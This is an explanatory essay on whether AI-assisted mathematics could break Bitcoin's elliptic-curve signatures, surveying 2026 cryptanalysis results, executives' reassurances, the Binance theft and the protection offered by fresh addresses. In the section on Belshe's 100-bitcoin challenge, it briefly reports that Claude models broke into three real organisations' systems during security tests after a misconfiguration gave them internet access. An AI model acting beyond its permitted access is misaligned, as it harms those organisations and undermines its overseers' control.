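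Lindell left out that hash functions have tended to fail slowly and in public. Hans Dobbertin found a serious flaw in the core of MD5 in 1996, eight years before the first full collisions, and the first theoretical attack on SHA-1 came twelve years before the two PDF files. Users had years to switch, though many didn't. Highly structured problems can fall much faster. Researchers had found attacks on variants of SIKE, but nobody had published a threat to the versions in use until the paper that broke them. So elliptic curves have the better record, but waiting for the "meaningful progress" that Hamilton asked for may be less wise with curves than with hash functions, because the first sign of progress could be the break itself.

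### Banks and software updates

Lindell pointed out that a sufficiently general break would let criminals forge the certificates browsers use to recognise a bank's website. They could also sign malware so that it passed for a banking app or even an entire operating system. There is a precedent in Flame, an espionage program discovered in 2012, which used a collision in the MD5 hash function to forge a Microsoft certificate and spread as a Windows update.

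The observation is correct, but it is an odd reason to dismiss the warning, because it concerns only how bad a break would be, not how likely one is. If L is larger than Drake suggested, a smaller chance of a break is enough to justify preparing. Matthew Green had the same widespread damage in mind and meant it as a reason for concern.

Lindell's point works better as a complaint that Drake framed the danger as a matter for the blockchain industry. Even so, blockchains would have problems of their own. A bank, unlike Bitcoin, can reverse a fraudulent payment, and browser makers can withdraw trust from a forged certificate, provided they still have a reliable way to deliver the change. A break could also conceivably affect Bitcoin and Ethereum but not the banks, because secp256k1 has a special structure that P-256, the curve in many bank certificates, does not share.

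### The argument from silence

Drake and his critics both based arguments on what had not been published. Drake found it suspicious that OpenAI's release contained so little cryptography, while Bourdon saw the lack of any credible published advance against ECDSA as a reason for calm.

Silence is evidence for a claim if silence is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. In Bourdon's case, academic cryptographers make their careers by breaking systems, and they normally publish what they find. Suppose there was a 5% chance that some academic had found a serious weakness in ECDSA, and a 90% chance that anyone who had would have published it by now. Hearing nothing is then very reassuring, because it cuts the 5% to about 0.5%.

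If the possible discoverer is an AI company that would publish such a result only 10% of the time, hearing nothing lowers the 5% only to about 4.5%. Bourdon's observation is therefore almost no evidence against a discovery by someone who would have kept it secret.

Drake had noticed a different gap, an absence of cryptography results of any kind, even harmless ones, where he expected some. Such a gap is evidence that someone was holding papers back if it is more likely with screening than without it. Cook, writing in November about the same gap in recent AI-assisted proofs, called it "one bit of evidence" and added that supporting evidence is not proof. In information theory, one bit of evidence doubles the odds. Someone who had thought screening 5% likely should then think it about 9.5% likely, still far below Drake's "base case". Drake may have started from a higher figure because of the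 censorship he says he witnessed, but readers who had not witnessed it had no reason to start there.

If a lack of published cryptography raises the suspicion, the cryptography that Anthropic and OpenAI published over the summer should lower it, unless a new restriction took effect before October.

An absence of thefts is harder for a company or a government to arrange than other kinds of silence. On *Moonshots* on 21 October, the investor Chamath Palihapitiya described the obvious crime: drain Satoshi's wallet, bet on a fall in Bitcoin's price, and then tell people. As long as those coins stay where they are, it is fairly unlikely that a thief with a fast method is at work, although a patient one might wait or start with other wallets. The unmoved coins are not evidence about whether an AI laboratory has such a method, because a laboratory would not steal them.

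According to Mowshowitz, much of the early rumour looks like a misreading of Scott Aaronson, who had said that the labs were almost certainly "sitting on one or more bombshells" and predicted that some of the new algorithms would break cryptosystems now in use. People seem to have repeated his forecast as news. Even after the December reports of unpublished findings at OpenAI and Anthropic, Mowshowitz's understanding was that nobody had "cracked" encryption. Knowing that a company is withholding a finding also doesn't tell anyone which system it affects, and Drake's advice to move coins depended on that system being ECDSA.

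## What had AI done to real cryptography by late 2026?

By the start of December 2026, AI had helped people weaken a proposed signature scheme, factor record-sized RSA numbers and overturn old beliefs about how fast certain computations can be done. Nobody had published a faster attack on a curve like Bitcoin's. The public record is incomplete because Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI have reported some further weaknesses privately to the US government.

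A break in Drake's sense would require cutting the work of recovering a key by a factor of about 2⁴⁹, or more than 500 trillion. The table lists the main published results and how they bear on ECDSA.

| Target | Result | In use? | Open to experts since | Bearing on ECDSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme (July) | Cost of attacking the smallest version fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸ | No, a candidate standard | About 2022 | A different and much younger problem |
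| AES cipher, cut from 10 rounds to 7 (July) | Attack 200 to 800 times faster, still impractical | Only the full cipher is | 2001 | Small gain against an old, well-studied design |
| RSA-260 and RSA-896 (September) | Factored | No, challenge numbers | 1991 | A known method, run more cheaply |
| Seeds of the US standard curves (October) | Origin explained | Yes | 2000 | No attack, and Bitcoin uses another curve |
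| Integer multiplication (October) | Fewer steps than the supposed minimum | Not a cipher | 1971 | No attack, but a long-held belief about speed was wrong |
| Structured lattices (November) | Quantum attack that is faster only at enormous sizes | Yes | About 2010 | No attack, and it needs a quantum computer |

### HAWK and AES

AI had weakened HAWK more than any other scheme. HAWK was a candidate in the contest NIST opened in 2022 for additional signature schemes that would resist quantum computers. It had reached the third round after two years of expert review, but nobody was using it yet. On 28 July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. The company's Claude Mythos Preview model had found, developed and checked the attack in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. It worked with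 one researcher, a theoretical computer scientist with no special expertise in lattices, the mathematics behind HAWK. The researcher mostly gave project-management advice, such as how to keep track of ideas.

"Halves" is a slight exaggeration for the smallest version, HAWK-256. Anthropic puts the expected work of recovering a key at 2³⁸, down from 2⁶⁴, while an exact halving of the exponent would give 2³². That is still a 67-million-fold reduction, enough to let an ordinary computer finish the computation. However, HAWK-256 was a challenge set for researchers to attack, not a proposed security level (The Hacker News, 2026). The larger versions remain impractical to break, but they would need keys twice as long to be as secure as their designers promised, which would remove much of the reason for choosing HAWK. The designers had known about the attack since June and withdrew the scheme within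 a week of the announcement, according to *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* (Wetmore, 2026).

A loss on this scale would break ECDSA. Halving the exponent would cut an attack from 2¹²⁸ steps to 2⁶⁴, which the imaginary machine that performs a billion billion steps a second would complete in 18 seconds. So it is no longer safe to assume that AI can find only small improvements. But HAWK was a young scheme, and the attack does not work even on other lattice schemes. Contests like NIST's are meant to expose weak candidates, and human researchers had already broken SIKE in an earlier one.

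AES, a cipher NIST adopted in 2001, is a better comparison for age, and few ciphers have had as much scrutiny. The 128-bit version scrambles data in ten rounds, and researchers often study versions with fewer. Mythos Preview improved the best attack of its kind on seven rounds by a factor of 200 to 800, again for about $100,000. The attack requires the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choosing, so nobody could ever carry it out, and it does not work on the full cipher. Even a factor of 800 is less than 2¹⁰, far short of 2⁴⁹.

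In its first runs, the model wrote that there was nothing easy to find in "the most-studied block cipher in existence". A researcher then sent it a few short messages telling it to aim higher, and it worked for three days almost without supervision before finding the main idea. A model's failure on a first attempt is weak evidence that a problem is out of its reach, which matters for the many problems missing from OpenAI's October release.

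Checking the AES result took longer than finding it. Two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was right, and Anthropic expects human checking to become a bottleneck for cryptography. Human checking would not slow down an attack on Bitcoin keys, because anyone who had computed a candidate private key k could multiply it by the generator point G and see at once whether the result was the public key.

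Announcements like these leave out most failures, so a benchmark, which counts both successes and failures, is more informative. CryptanalysisBench, which Anthropic built with several universities and released in July, has 191 tasks. The Hacker News reports that five models each broke between 65% and 86% of the schemes in the easier tier, and between 6 and 12 full-strength schemes in the harder one. AI can therefore do real cryptanalysis, but its largest published gains have come against weak, new or deliberately cut-down designs.

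### The RSA records

RSA, which dates from 1977, relies on the difficulty of factoring, which means finding the two large prime numbers that were multiplied to make a given product. In 1991 the company that sold RSA published a list of such products as a challenge. Factoring one of them shows how large a key people can break in practice, though it exposes nobody's secrets.

The factoring record had stood since 2020, when a team factored the 250-digit RSA-250 using thousands of computers over several months. On 3 September 2026 Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, posted a factor of RSA-260, which has 862 bits. Sixteen days later Stephen Weis, a researcher at Anthropic, factored the 896-bit RSA-896. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives little more than the two primes, but anyone can verify the result by multiplying them together.

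It isn't clear how much AI contributed to factoring RSA-260. *What's the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?* (Hall) reported that Lu seemed to have used none, although posts from Devin, Cognition's AI agent, conflicted with this. Lu credited "good old paper and pencil", probably as a joke. AI's role in factoring RSA-896 is better documented. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software to graphics processors. The run took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, equivalent to roughly 1,100 processors running at once. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) notes that the processors would otherwise have been idle.

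Neither result threatens the RSA keys that most websites use, which have at least 2,048 bits. The monitoring site *Is RSA broken?* (2026) attributes the year's records to faster engineering. It estimates that a 2,048-bit key is about 35 billion times harder to factor than RSA-896 with the same method. At that rate, a million graphics processors would need about a million years.

Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reports that in November AI agents from Google DeepMind, working with cryptographers, found cheaper ways to factor 1,024-bit RSA keys and to forge signatures made with them. Experts gave up on this key size long ago, and NIST stopped allowing it for new signatures after 2013, but some old systems still use it. Of all the published results, these attacks come closest to harming something in use.

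The RSA records also give a rough idea of how much computation people can now carry out. In *New RSA number factored*, Cook puts an 862-bit RSA key, the size of RSA-260, at a security level of about 74 bits. Bitcoin's curve is rated at 128 bits, so by this measure breaking one Bitcoin key would take about 18 quadrillion (2⁵⁴) times as much work as factoring RSA-260. Better software and more processors will not close a gap of that size. The factorisations therefore add very little to Drake's case, which depends on somebody finding a new method.

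In late November a rumour spread that AI had found such a method for RSA. BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026) traced it to six AI-generated papers from Google Research. Charles Guillemet, chief technology officer of the hardware-wallet maker Ledger, explained that the papers proved, without relying on unproven assumptions, how long an existing factoring method takes, but did not make it faster. Lindell had warned against confusing a hard theorem with a hard computation in this way.

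### The seeds behind the US standard curves

Nine days after Drake's warning, Anthropic published a discovery about ECDSA, and the timing made it easy to mistake for an attack. The US standard of 2000 included elliptic curves, among them P-256, whose constants came from "seed" numbers that the National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied without explanation. Some people suspected that the agency had tried many seeds until it found one that produced a curve with a secret weakness.

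Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) reported that the seeds came from an ordinary random number generator started with a timestamp from the computer's clock. The model worked this out in less than half an hour, according to TWiT's *How AI Cracked the Mystery of ECDSA Curves* (2026). The accepted story had been that Jerry Solinas, an NSA mathematician, made the seeds by hashing a joke, something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise", and then forgot the wording. Amateurs, including Weis, had looked for the phrase, which never existed.

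The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda had offered a bounty for the answer three years earlier. He checked it with his own program, which reproduced the published seeds. The P-256 seed came from a clock reading of 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997. *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (2026) calculates that even if the agency had been free to pick any of the roughly 63 million (2²⁶) seconds in 1997 and 1998, and any of the first 16 suitable curves that followed from it, it would have had only about 2³⁰ options. The best-known scenario for a planted weakness needed 2⁷⁰. With 2³⁰ options, the agency could have expected to find a weak curve only if at least one curve in a billion was weak.

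The generator yields about twice as many acceptable seeds as the standard's authors published, and Valsorda could find no good reason for the omissions. He allowed generously for them in his estimate of 2³⁰.

This was good news for the banks and websites that use P-256, and Anthropic told readers they didn't need to do anything. It changed almost nothing for cryptocurrency, because ECDSA works with many curves, and Bitcoin and Ethereum use it with secp256k1, which has no seed. EconoTimes' *Claude AI Uncovers NSA Curve Mystery, Sparks Satoshi Debate* (2026) reported that the news revived discussion of why Bitcoin's founder had picked a different curve. Nobody knows whether the reason was distrust of the NSA's seeds, but if it was, that distrust now looks misplaced.

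The episode is a small warning about long records of failure. The puzzle went unsolved for years partly because searchers trusted a recollection that turned out to be false. Forty years without a faster attack on elliptic curves is less reassuring if most of the people who tried had similar ideas. But once someone had guessed the right kind of generator, a computer could try every second of those two years, whereas no known idea reduces the search for a Bitcoin key to anything like that size.

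### When beliefs about speed turn out to be wrong

The history of multiplication is a strong mathematical argument against assuming that a familiar method can't be beaten. The usual way of multiplying two n-digit numbers takes about n² steps. Around 1960 Andrei Kolmogorov conjectured that no method could be substantially faster, but a student, Anatoly Karatsuba, disproved this within about a week. In 1971 Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen came close to n log n steps and conjectured that this was the minimum. David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven reached n log n in 2019.

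OpenAI's algorithm of 6 October 2026, which needs very slightly fewer, overturned a belief that was 14 years older than elliptic-curve cryptography.

The same release also improved on the standard fast method for the Fourier transform, a computation that splits a signal into its frequencies and that engineers use everywhere from audio to medical imaging. The standard method dates from 1965 and takes about n log n operations. The first improvement was again tiny. Seven weeks later, on 24 November, OpenAI settled how few operations are needed in the standard model of such computations, with a computer-checked proof. Andreas Maier, who reported the result in December, gives the minimum as about n√(log n). For a million data points, log n is about 20 and its square root about 4.5, so the count falls by a factor of about 4.5, ignoring constants.

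A factor of 4.5 is tiny compared with 500 trillion, but the small savings in October don't show how much a faster method, if one exists, could save on the discrete logarithm problem behind Bitcoin's signatures. A method has to read its input, which takes about n steps, so for a million data points no discovery could have saved more than a factor of about 20. The discrete logarithm leaves far more room for improvement, because the best known method takes 2¹²⁸ steps, while computing a public key takes only a few hundred.

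On 26 October, OpenAI announced that its model had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis says, roughly, that when n switches must each be set to "true" or "false" to satisfy a long list of conditions, the work needed to solve the hardest cases grows exponentially with n. Computer scientists had used it to argue that many other problems are hard. Popular AI (2026) explained in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* that the hypothesis's failure does not make P equal to NP.

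The algorithm doesn't speed up any practical computation either. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the version with the best bound tries every combination unless the puzzle has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. The observable universe contains about 2²⁶⁶ atoms. Mathematicians state most hardness assumptions for inputs that grow without limit, whereas a Bitcoin key always has 256 bits. So someone could in principle refute the assumption behind ECDSA in the same sense, and the result would be newsworthy, without putting any coins at risk.

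Something similar has already happened to the lattice schemes that are supposed to replace ECDSA and RSA. In November Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for certain problems on structured lattices, the kind that NIST's main post-quantum standards use because they are efficient. Ryan (2026) points out in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that Chrome, Safari, Signal and iMessage all support one of these standards, ML-KEM. He advises users to do nothing for now, since no practical attack exists and they are more likely to lose data through a rushed change than through an attack.

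The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 cryptographers, examined the work. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concludes that the new algorithm needs vastly more computation to break the standards than older attacks, which were already far from feasible. Even for the smallest keys, it would need well over 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. It becomes faster than the older attacks only for structures far larger than any in use, though CIRG expects improvements soon. Anthropic found no better attack of any kind on unstructured lattices. This fits Drake's view that mathematical structure is a liability, although elliptic curves and lattices have very different structures.

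CIRG also mentions that other researchers have used the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis to design slightly faster attacks on structured lattices for ordinary computers. These too are faster only in theory. Still, researchers took about a month to apply a result in pure complexity theory to cryptanalysis, which counts against Lindell's dismissal of "amazing math".

Even after these results, lattices look far safer than elliptic curves against a quantum computer. Outsiders can't judge how the two compare against ordinary computers, because they know too little about what AI has already tried. CIRG urged the laboratories to publish which systems their models had failed to break and how much effort they had spent on each. For someone deciding whether to move bitcoin, a report that a long, well-funded attempt to break secp256k1 had failed would be more useful than any of the successes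 above.

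## Why did Mike Belshe and Changpeng Zhao deny that AI would break Bitcoin?

Mike Belshe and Changpeng Zhao, whose expertise is in guarding keys rather than number theory, both told the public that AI would not break Bitcoin's cryptography. Belshe runs BitGo, a US custodian that stores cryptocurrency for funds and companies. Zhao co-founded Binance, the world's largest crypto exchange, and stepped down as its chief executive in 2023. Businesses that look after other people's coins had to tell their customers something, although in October nobody outside the AI companies knew what the companies' models had tried against Bitcoin's elliptic curve.

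### Belshe on AI and quantum computers

Belshe answered Drake on 8 October, the day after the warning. Singh (2026) reports in *BitGo CEO Mike Belshe Rejects Claim That AI Can Break Bitcoin* that Belshe rejected the claim that AI will break Bitcoin's cryptography but agreed that the industry should protect wallets against quantum computers now.

Someone can reasonably hold both positions, because a quantum attack needs only a large enough machine, while a classical attack needs a method that may not exist.

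But in July, Belshe had told a conference in New York that he was "not actually afraid of quantum" either, according to the transcript *Mike Belshe and Dylan LeClair on Bitcoin's Cycle, Quantum, and Public Markets* (2026). (The transcript mixes up its speakers, but this one later describes taking his company public, as BitGo had done in January.) When he presented BitGo to investors, he was surprised that quantum computing was one of their top three questions. So he wanted the industry to get a quantum-resistant algorithm into Bitcoin "ASAP", which would take "this massive thing off the table".

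So Belshe favoured protection against a danger he thought was small because it would reassure people who were more worried. That is a reasonable motive, since fear can hold down the price of bitcoin whether or not it is justified. But it applies equally to fear of AI, which the same upgrade would help calm. By the reasoning he gave in July, Belshe could have called Drake's warning baseless and still cited it as another reason to upgrade quickly.

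His denial matters for the choice of quantum-resistant algorithm. In July he wanted developers to stop debating which one was best and "just put one in", with enough review to avoid mistakes. That is fairly sensible if quantum computers are the only danger, but the debate is worth having if AI mathematics is also a danger, because some of the candidates might be vulnerable to it. Buterin feared that lattice schemes were.

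### The 100 bitcoin that nobody took

In August Belshe had put 100 bitcoin, then worth about $6.3 million, into a public wallet and challenged Anthropic's Claude models to steal it, but nobody took the coins. NDTV's *'Steal 100 Bitcoin': BitGo CEO Challenges Claude To Hack $6.3 Million Wallet* reports that he was responding to a disclosure Anthropic had made a few days earlier. Claude models had got into the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity tests, after a configuration error left the models connected to the internet.

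The fact that nobody claimed Belshe's prize is almost no evidence about whether ECDSA is secure. The prize tests ECDSA only if someone capable of breaking it tries to claim the money, and NDTV reported no attempt by Anthropic. Anyone else with a fast method had far more valuable targets. Stone cites an estimate by the data company Glassnode that about 6.26 million bitcoin, 31% of the supply, sit at addresses whose public keys are already visible. At the August price, they were worth about $394 billion, 62,600 times Belshe's prize. Taking the 100 bitcoin would also have warned the owners of the rest.

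The wallet may not have depended on ECDSA alone. BitGo's standard design has three keys and requires signatures from any two. In the usual Bitcoin version, the address is a hash that covers all three public keys, so if the challenge wallet had never made a payment, a thief would have had no public key from which to derive a private key.

If the keys were visible, the thief would have needed two private keys instead of one. That doubles the work, from 2¹²⁸ steps to 2¹²⁹ with the best published method, or from one week to two in Drake's example. Requiring a second key therefore gives barely any protection against a mathematical break, though it works very well against someone who has stolen one laptop.

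The challenge makes more sense as a boast about BitGo's operational security, which the news from Anthropic had brought to mind. Even so, it is weak evidence of that security, because BitGo guards much larger sums for its clients and thieves already had a stronger reason to attack it. The challenge does suggest that Belshe believed what he said, but it was also cheap publicity. If he thought there was a 1% chance of losing the coins, the expected cost was $63,000.

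A series of smaller challenges would be more informative than a single full-strength prize, which gives no warning before someone takes it. Certicom, the company behind the standard that defines Bitcoin's curve, published such a series in 1997. It started with 79-bit elliptic-curve problems, and volunteers had solved the 109-bit ones by 2004. If someone suddenly solved much larger problems in such a series, everyone would learn that methods had improved while 256-bit keys were still safe.

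### Who profits from alarm, and who from calm

In May, Belshe had used a different argument against a warning from Project Eleven, a company that sells protection against quantum computers. It had said that these computers could seriously threaten Bitcoin by 2030 and would more likely than not break current encryption by 2033. Belshe called Project Eleven a "company whose business model depends on people freaking out about quantum computing", according to Live Bitcoin News' *BitGo CEO Pushes Back on Claims Quantum Computing Could Threaten BTC*. Drake later referred people to Project Eleven's list of exposed Bitcoin keys.

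Belshe was right that a warning from such a firm is weak evidence. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that the danger is real, and that the firm would issue a warning 95% of the time if the danger were real and 90% of the time if it were not. The warning should raise that 10% estimate only to about 10.5%.

The same arithmetic applies to a custodian. If BitGo would publicly reassure people 95% of the time when their coins were safe and 90% of the time when they were in danger, its reassurance should lower a reader's 10% estimate of the danger only to about 9.5%. Anyone who discounts Project Eleven for its interests should discount Belshe and Zhao about as heavily. That leaves the claims outsiders can check. Project Eleven put the number of exposed bitcoin at nearly 6.9 million under certain scenarios, and Glassnode's figure is only about 9% lower, so Project Eleven's interests don't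 seem to have distorted that number much.

Belshe also had a better argument available in May. A month earlier, Live Bitcoin News notes, a researcher had reportedly used quantum hardware to extract a 15-bit elliptic-curve key. There are fewer than 33,000 such keys, so a laptop can try them all in a moment, whereas Bitcoin's keys have 256 bits. Project Eleven answered that progress might come all at once after years with little to show. That could be true, but it leaves critics with nothing to measure until the break arrives, and Drake's warning had the same problem.

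A custodian such as BitGo has reasons to take the threat seriously as well as to calm fears about it. A break would ruin a custodian that had ignored the danger, while a milder scare might lead nervous owners to hand their keys to a professional. BitGo's investors were also asking about quantum computers. Reassuring them would help the company, as would an upgrade that ended the worry, and Belshe called for both calm and an upgrade. His interests could explain his whole position, but that doesn't make any of it false.

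*Coinbase CEO declares Code Red* (Roberts, 2026) reported that on 3 December Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, shared a memo declaring an internal "Code Red" to speed up work on post-quantum protections. The memo is better evidence of how seriously Coinbase took a US government warning than of any weakness in ECDSA. People learn more from a company's alarm when it could hurt the company's business, as telling customers that their security needs urgent improvement normally could. But Armstrong published the memo the morning after AI companies had responded to the government's warning, when silence might have frightened customers more, so the alarm was not clearly against Coinbase's interest.

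### Zhao on the nearer danger

Zhao joined the argument on 23 October with two posts on X. He dismissed the idea that AI would break Bitcoin's cryptography, and said that people who worried about it were overlooking the risks to banks and the rest of the internet, according to Ishtiaque (2026), in *Binance Founder CZ Makes Shocking Claim About AI Hacking*. He considered phishing, in which criminals pose as someone the victim trusts, a more pressing danger. Francis (2026) reported in *Bitcoin News* that Zhao said leaked personal data makes phishing easier. Messages that contain the victim's real name, address and account history are much more convincing, and AI can write thousands of them. Zhao also warned that no crypto wallet is "100% safe".

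A November column by the Chinese media account 字母榜 on the news site ifeng has a bolder version, in which Zhao said that cryptocurrency was more secure than banks and the internet. The column mocks him and appeared in a section where users post their own material, so it is a weak source for his exact meaning, but the reported remark fits the comparison that Ishtiaque describes.

Zhao's argument was about priorities, and it gives no reason to think the discrete logarithm problem is hard. It could be good advice even if Drake were right, because someone who falls for a phishing message today loses their coins whether or not AI breaks the elliptic curve next year.

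### How thieves took $6.3 billion from Binance

Six days after Zhao's posts, attackers took about $6.34 billion from Binance in what may be the largest financial theft ever. They had been preparing for months. Binance (2026) published its initial findings on 3 November, and AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026) adds some details. (The headline figure is in Singapore dollars.)

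In June an engineer on the team that runs Binance's wallets searched the web for a popular AI coding tool and downloaded a tampered installer from an advertisement that attackers had placed above the real result. Binance noticed, replaced his computer and changed his passwords, but the attackers had already learned who worked on the wallets.

In September a second engineer, who was looking for a new job, heard from a "project director" on a legitimate recruitment site. He had separate live video interviews with people posing as a personnel officer and the chief executive of a company that did not exist. He then downloaded their code, which gave them access to his computer. On 20 October the attackers used that computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two wallet developers' machines. They were already inside Binance's systems when Zhao told the public on 23 October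 to worry about phishing.

The theft began on 29 October at 20:05 UTC. The attackers used one of the developers' computers to reach the internal service that signs Binance's transactions, and had it approve payments outside the normal withdrawal process. Five hot wallets, the internet-connected ones that an exchange uses for daily business, sent 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP in four minutes. Other coins followed, including 18,270 bitcoin, worth about $1.5 billion.

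Binance suspended withdrawals, but on Ethereum the attackers had already used the signing service to give their own program partial control over a wallet, so they could keep moving money without using Binance's withdrawal system. The last unauthorised transfer went through at 23:56, nearly four hours after the first.

Binance and its partners froze or intercepted about $2.85 billion, leaving roughly $3.5 billion missing. Binance promised to cover the loss itself. On 31 October the FBI announced that North Korea "was responsible for the theft" (Radcliffe, *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*). The FBI and the US Secret Service named the hacking group TraderTraitor, which by then was disguising the money's origin through thousands of apparently automated transactions (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*). North Korea denies involvement.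 The FBI had blamed the same group for the previous record theft, $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025.

### Where Zhao was right, and where he wasn't

The theft supports Zhao's view that thieves would bypass the cryptography rather than break it. Binance said in its *Security Incident Update*, posted within hours, that it had found no evidence that any private key had leaked. The signatures were genuine, so the computers that checked them correctly accepted them.

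Two other large thefts in the third quarter of 2026 followed the same pattern, according to 字母榜. Attackers took about $388 million from the exchange Bitget through a flaw in another company's security product, and about $319 million from the Liquid Network through a software bug.

TraderTraitor's methods are also weak evidence that North Korea had no fast way to compute private keys in October, because a group that had one would have little need to spend months on fake job interviews. But these methods are not evidence about what AI laboratories can do, and they are very little evidence about what anyone might find next year.

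Zhao was less accurate about the form the danger would take. Phishing with leaked data mostly threatens individual customers, and Binance wrote that its case was not "a simple phishing incident". The attackers did get in by deception, but they targeted employees, so no customer could have prevented the loss by ignoring a suspicious message. Zhao later conceded at the Oxford Union that staff had not followed "some basic internal security procedures" (Ingham, 2026, *Crypto industry hit by three or four hacks a day*).

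The theft also poses a problem for executives who rely on dividing up keys. Binance's Ethereum wallet used multiparty computation, so there was no single private key to steal, but the attackers could request valid signatures from the signing service. The design also slowed the rescue because, without a single key, Binance had to work out a special procedure to cancel the attackers' permissions. BitGo uses multiparty computation in some of its wallets too. The theft doesn't show that BitGo has the same weakness, but dividing a key protects money only if the system that requests signatures is also secure.

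The comparison with banks fared worst. Zhao defended it at the Oxford Union, saying that "many banks are getting hacked but we don't know", whereas anyone can see a theft on a blockchain. His argument has some merit. Within days of the Binance theft, attackers took €100 million from a French lender, and *The weaknesses that cost Binance $6.3 billion are already hitting Europe's banks* (Birchall, 2026) traces both thefts to the same weaknesses.

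But that raid was tiny by comparison, and secret bank robberies can't show that crypto is safer when nobody knows how many there were. Binance lost the equivalent of about 3.9% of the $162.8 billion it held for customers according to its 2025 annual report. If Zhao meant only that Bitcoin's network is harder to break into than a bank, the theft doesn't refute him. But a secure network does little to protect people who keep their bitcoin at an exchange, which has employees and laptops just as a bank does.

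Zhao also changed his emphasis on AI after the theft. "AI is just making hacking so much easier now," he told Yahoo Finance, in a remark reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026). At Oxford he said that AI helped the attackers understand Binance's systems very quickly once they had found one weakness. By 30 November he was urging companies to monitor the traffic leaving their networks and fix software flaws faster, according to EconoTimes' *Zhao Urges Outbound Monitoring as AI Speeds Vulnerability Searches* (2026). These remarks don't contradict what he had said about cryptography, but they are hard to reconcile with how he had played down worries about AI hacking crypto before the theft.

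How much AI contributed is uncertain. 字母榜 cites the blockchain analysis company Chainalysis as saying that the transfers were too fast even for people using scripts. Roberts (2026), in *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack*, found no evidence that AI agents had carried out the attack directly, though he thought the speed suggested that the hackers had used AI to improve their methods. His reading is safer because Binance's account describes a malicious script and months of deception, and the only AI it says was involved in the attack is the company's own internal tool.

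A danger can be more immediate without being larger. At the October price of about $81,000, the bitcoin with visible public keys were worth roughly $507 billion. A 1% chance of losing all of them is an expected loss of about $5 billion, not far below what the thieves took from Binance. That estimate is too high in one respect, because at Drake's example speed of one key a week, an attacker would get only a small part of the coins before owners reacted. But it also leaves out the fall in the price of everyone else's coins.

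Binance could promise to repay its customers, which no exchange could do if the signatures themselves had failed. When Binance reopened withdrawals, customers took out only about 2% of its assets, far less than the 20% to 40% Zhao had feared.

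## Would moving coins to fresh addresses protect them?

Fresh addresses are meant only to hide public keys from a thief who could break the curve. They would not have stopped the Binance thieves, who got the exchange's own systems to sign the payments. Several of Drake's critics doubted that fresh addresses would keep the keys hidden, or that hiding them would be worth much. Haseeb Qureshi, a managing partner at the crypto investment firm Dragonfly, called the warning "cryptographic doomerism". He argued that a fresh address protects coins only until they move, and that coins still protected would be worthless anyway if thieves were stealing and selling all the others.

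### When the key is visible

Suppose Alice keeps 10 bitcoin at an address she first spent from two years ago, so its public key has been on the blockchain since then. She follows Drake's advice on 1 March and pays Bob one bitcoin on 1 September.

| Time | What happens | Where Alice's savings are | Their public key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1 March | Nothing | Old address | Visible |
| 1 March, 12:00 | Alice broadcasts a transfer of all 10 bitcoin | Old address | Visible |
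| 1 March, 12:10 | The network records the transfer | First fresh address | Hidden |
| March to September | Nothing | First fresh address | Hidden |
| 1 September, 12:00 | Alice broadcasts a payment of 1 bitcoin to Bob and 9 to herself | First fresh address | Visible |
| 1 September, 12:10 | The network records the payment | Second fresh address | Hidden |

In the six months after the move, the key to Alice's savings is visible for about ten minutes. Qureshi is right that spending reveals the key, but ten minutes later it no longer controls any coins. Sending change to a fresh address every time matters more than the first move. If Alice had sent her change back to the first fresh address, the other nine bitcoin would have been exposed from September onwards.

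### A week per key, or nine minutes

Whether those ten minutes are dangerous depends on how long it takes to recover a key. New blocks arrive on Bitcoin at random, ten minutes apart on average, so the chance that a payment is still waiting after t minutes is

e^(−t/10),

if the owner pays a high enough fee to get into the next block.

| Time needed to recover a key | Chance that the payment is still waiting |
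|---|---|
| One week | Practically zero |
| One hour | About 1 in 400 |
| 30 minutes | 5% |
| Nine minutes | 41% |
| One minute | 90% |

Qureshi's objection holds if breaking a key takes minutes, but not if it takes a week, as in the break Drake described. At a week per key, Alice could keep spending for years, provided she never left money at a used address. If a break took minutes, her coins would be safe while they remained unspent, but every payment would put everything at that address at risk, including the change.

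The nine-minute figure is an estimate for a future quantum computer built from superconducting circuits. It comes from Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, the Google paper that Drake co-authored. They think a high fee could probably protect any payment if recovering a key took longer than 30 minutes to an hour. Congestion increases the risk, because a payment can then wait for days.

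Ethereum is safer than Bitcoin here because it records a payment in about 12 seconds. Even a break that took only nine minutes would normally come too late. But an Ethereum payment leaves the rest of the balance at the old address, and the owner has to move that separately, along with any tokens. Drake therefore wanted owners to empty the old address in the same block if possible.

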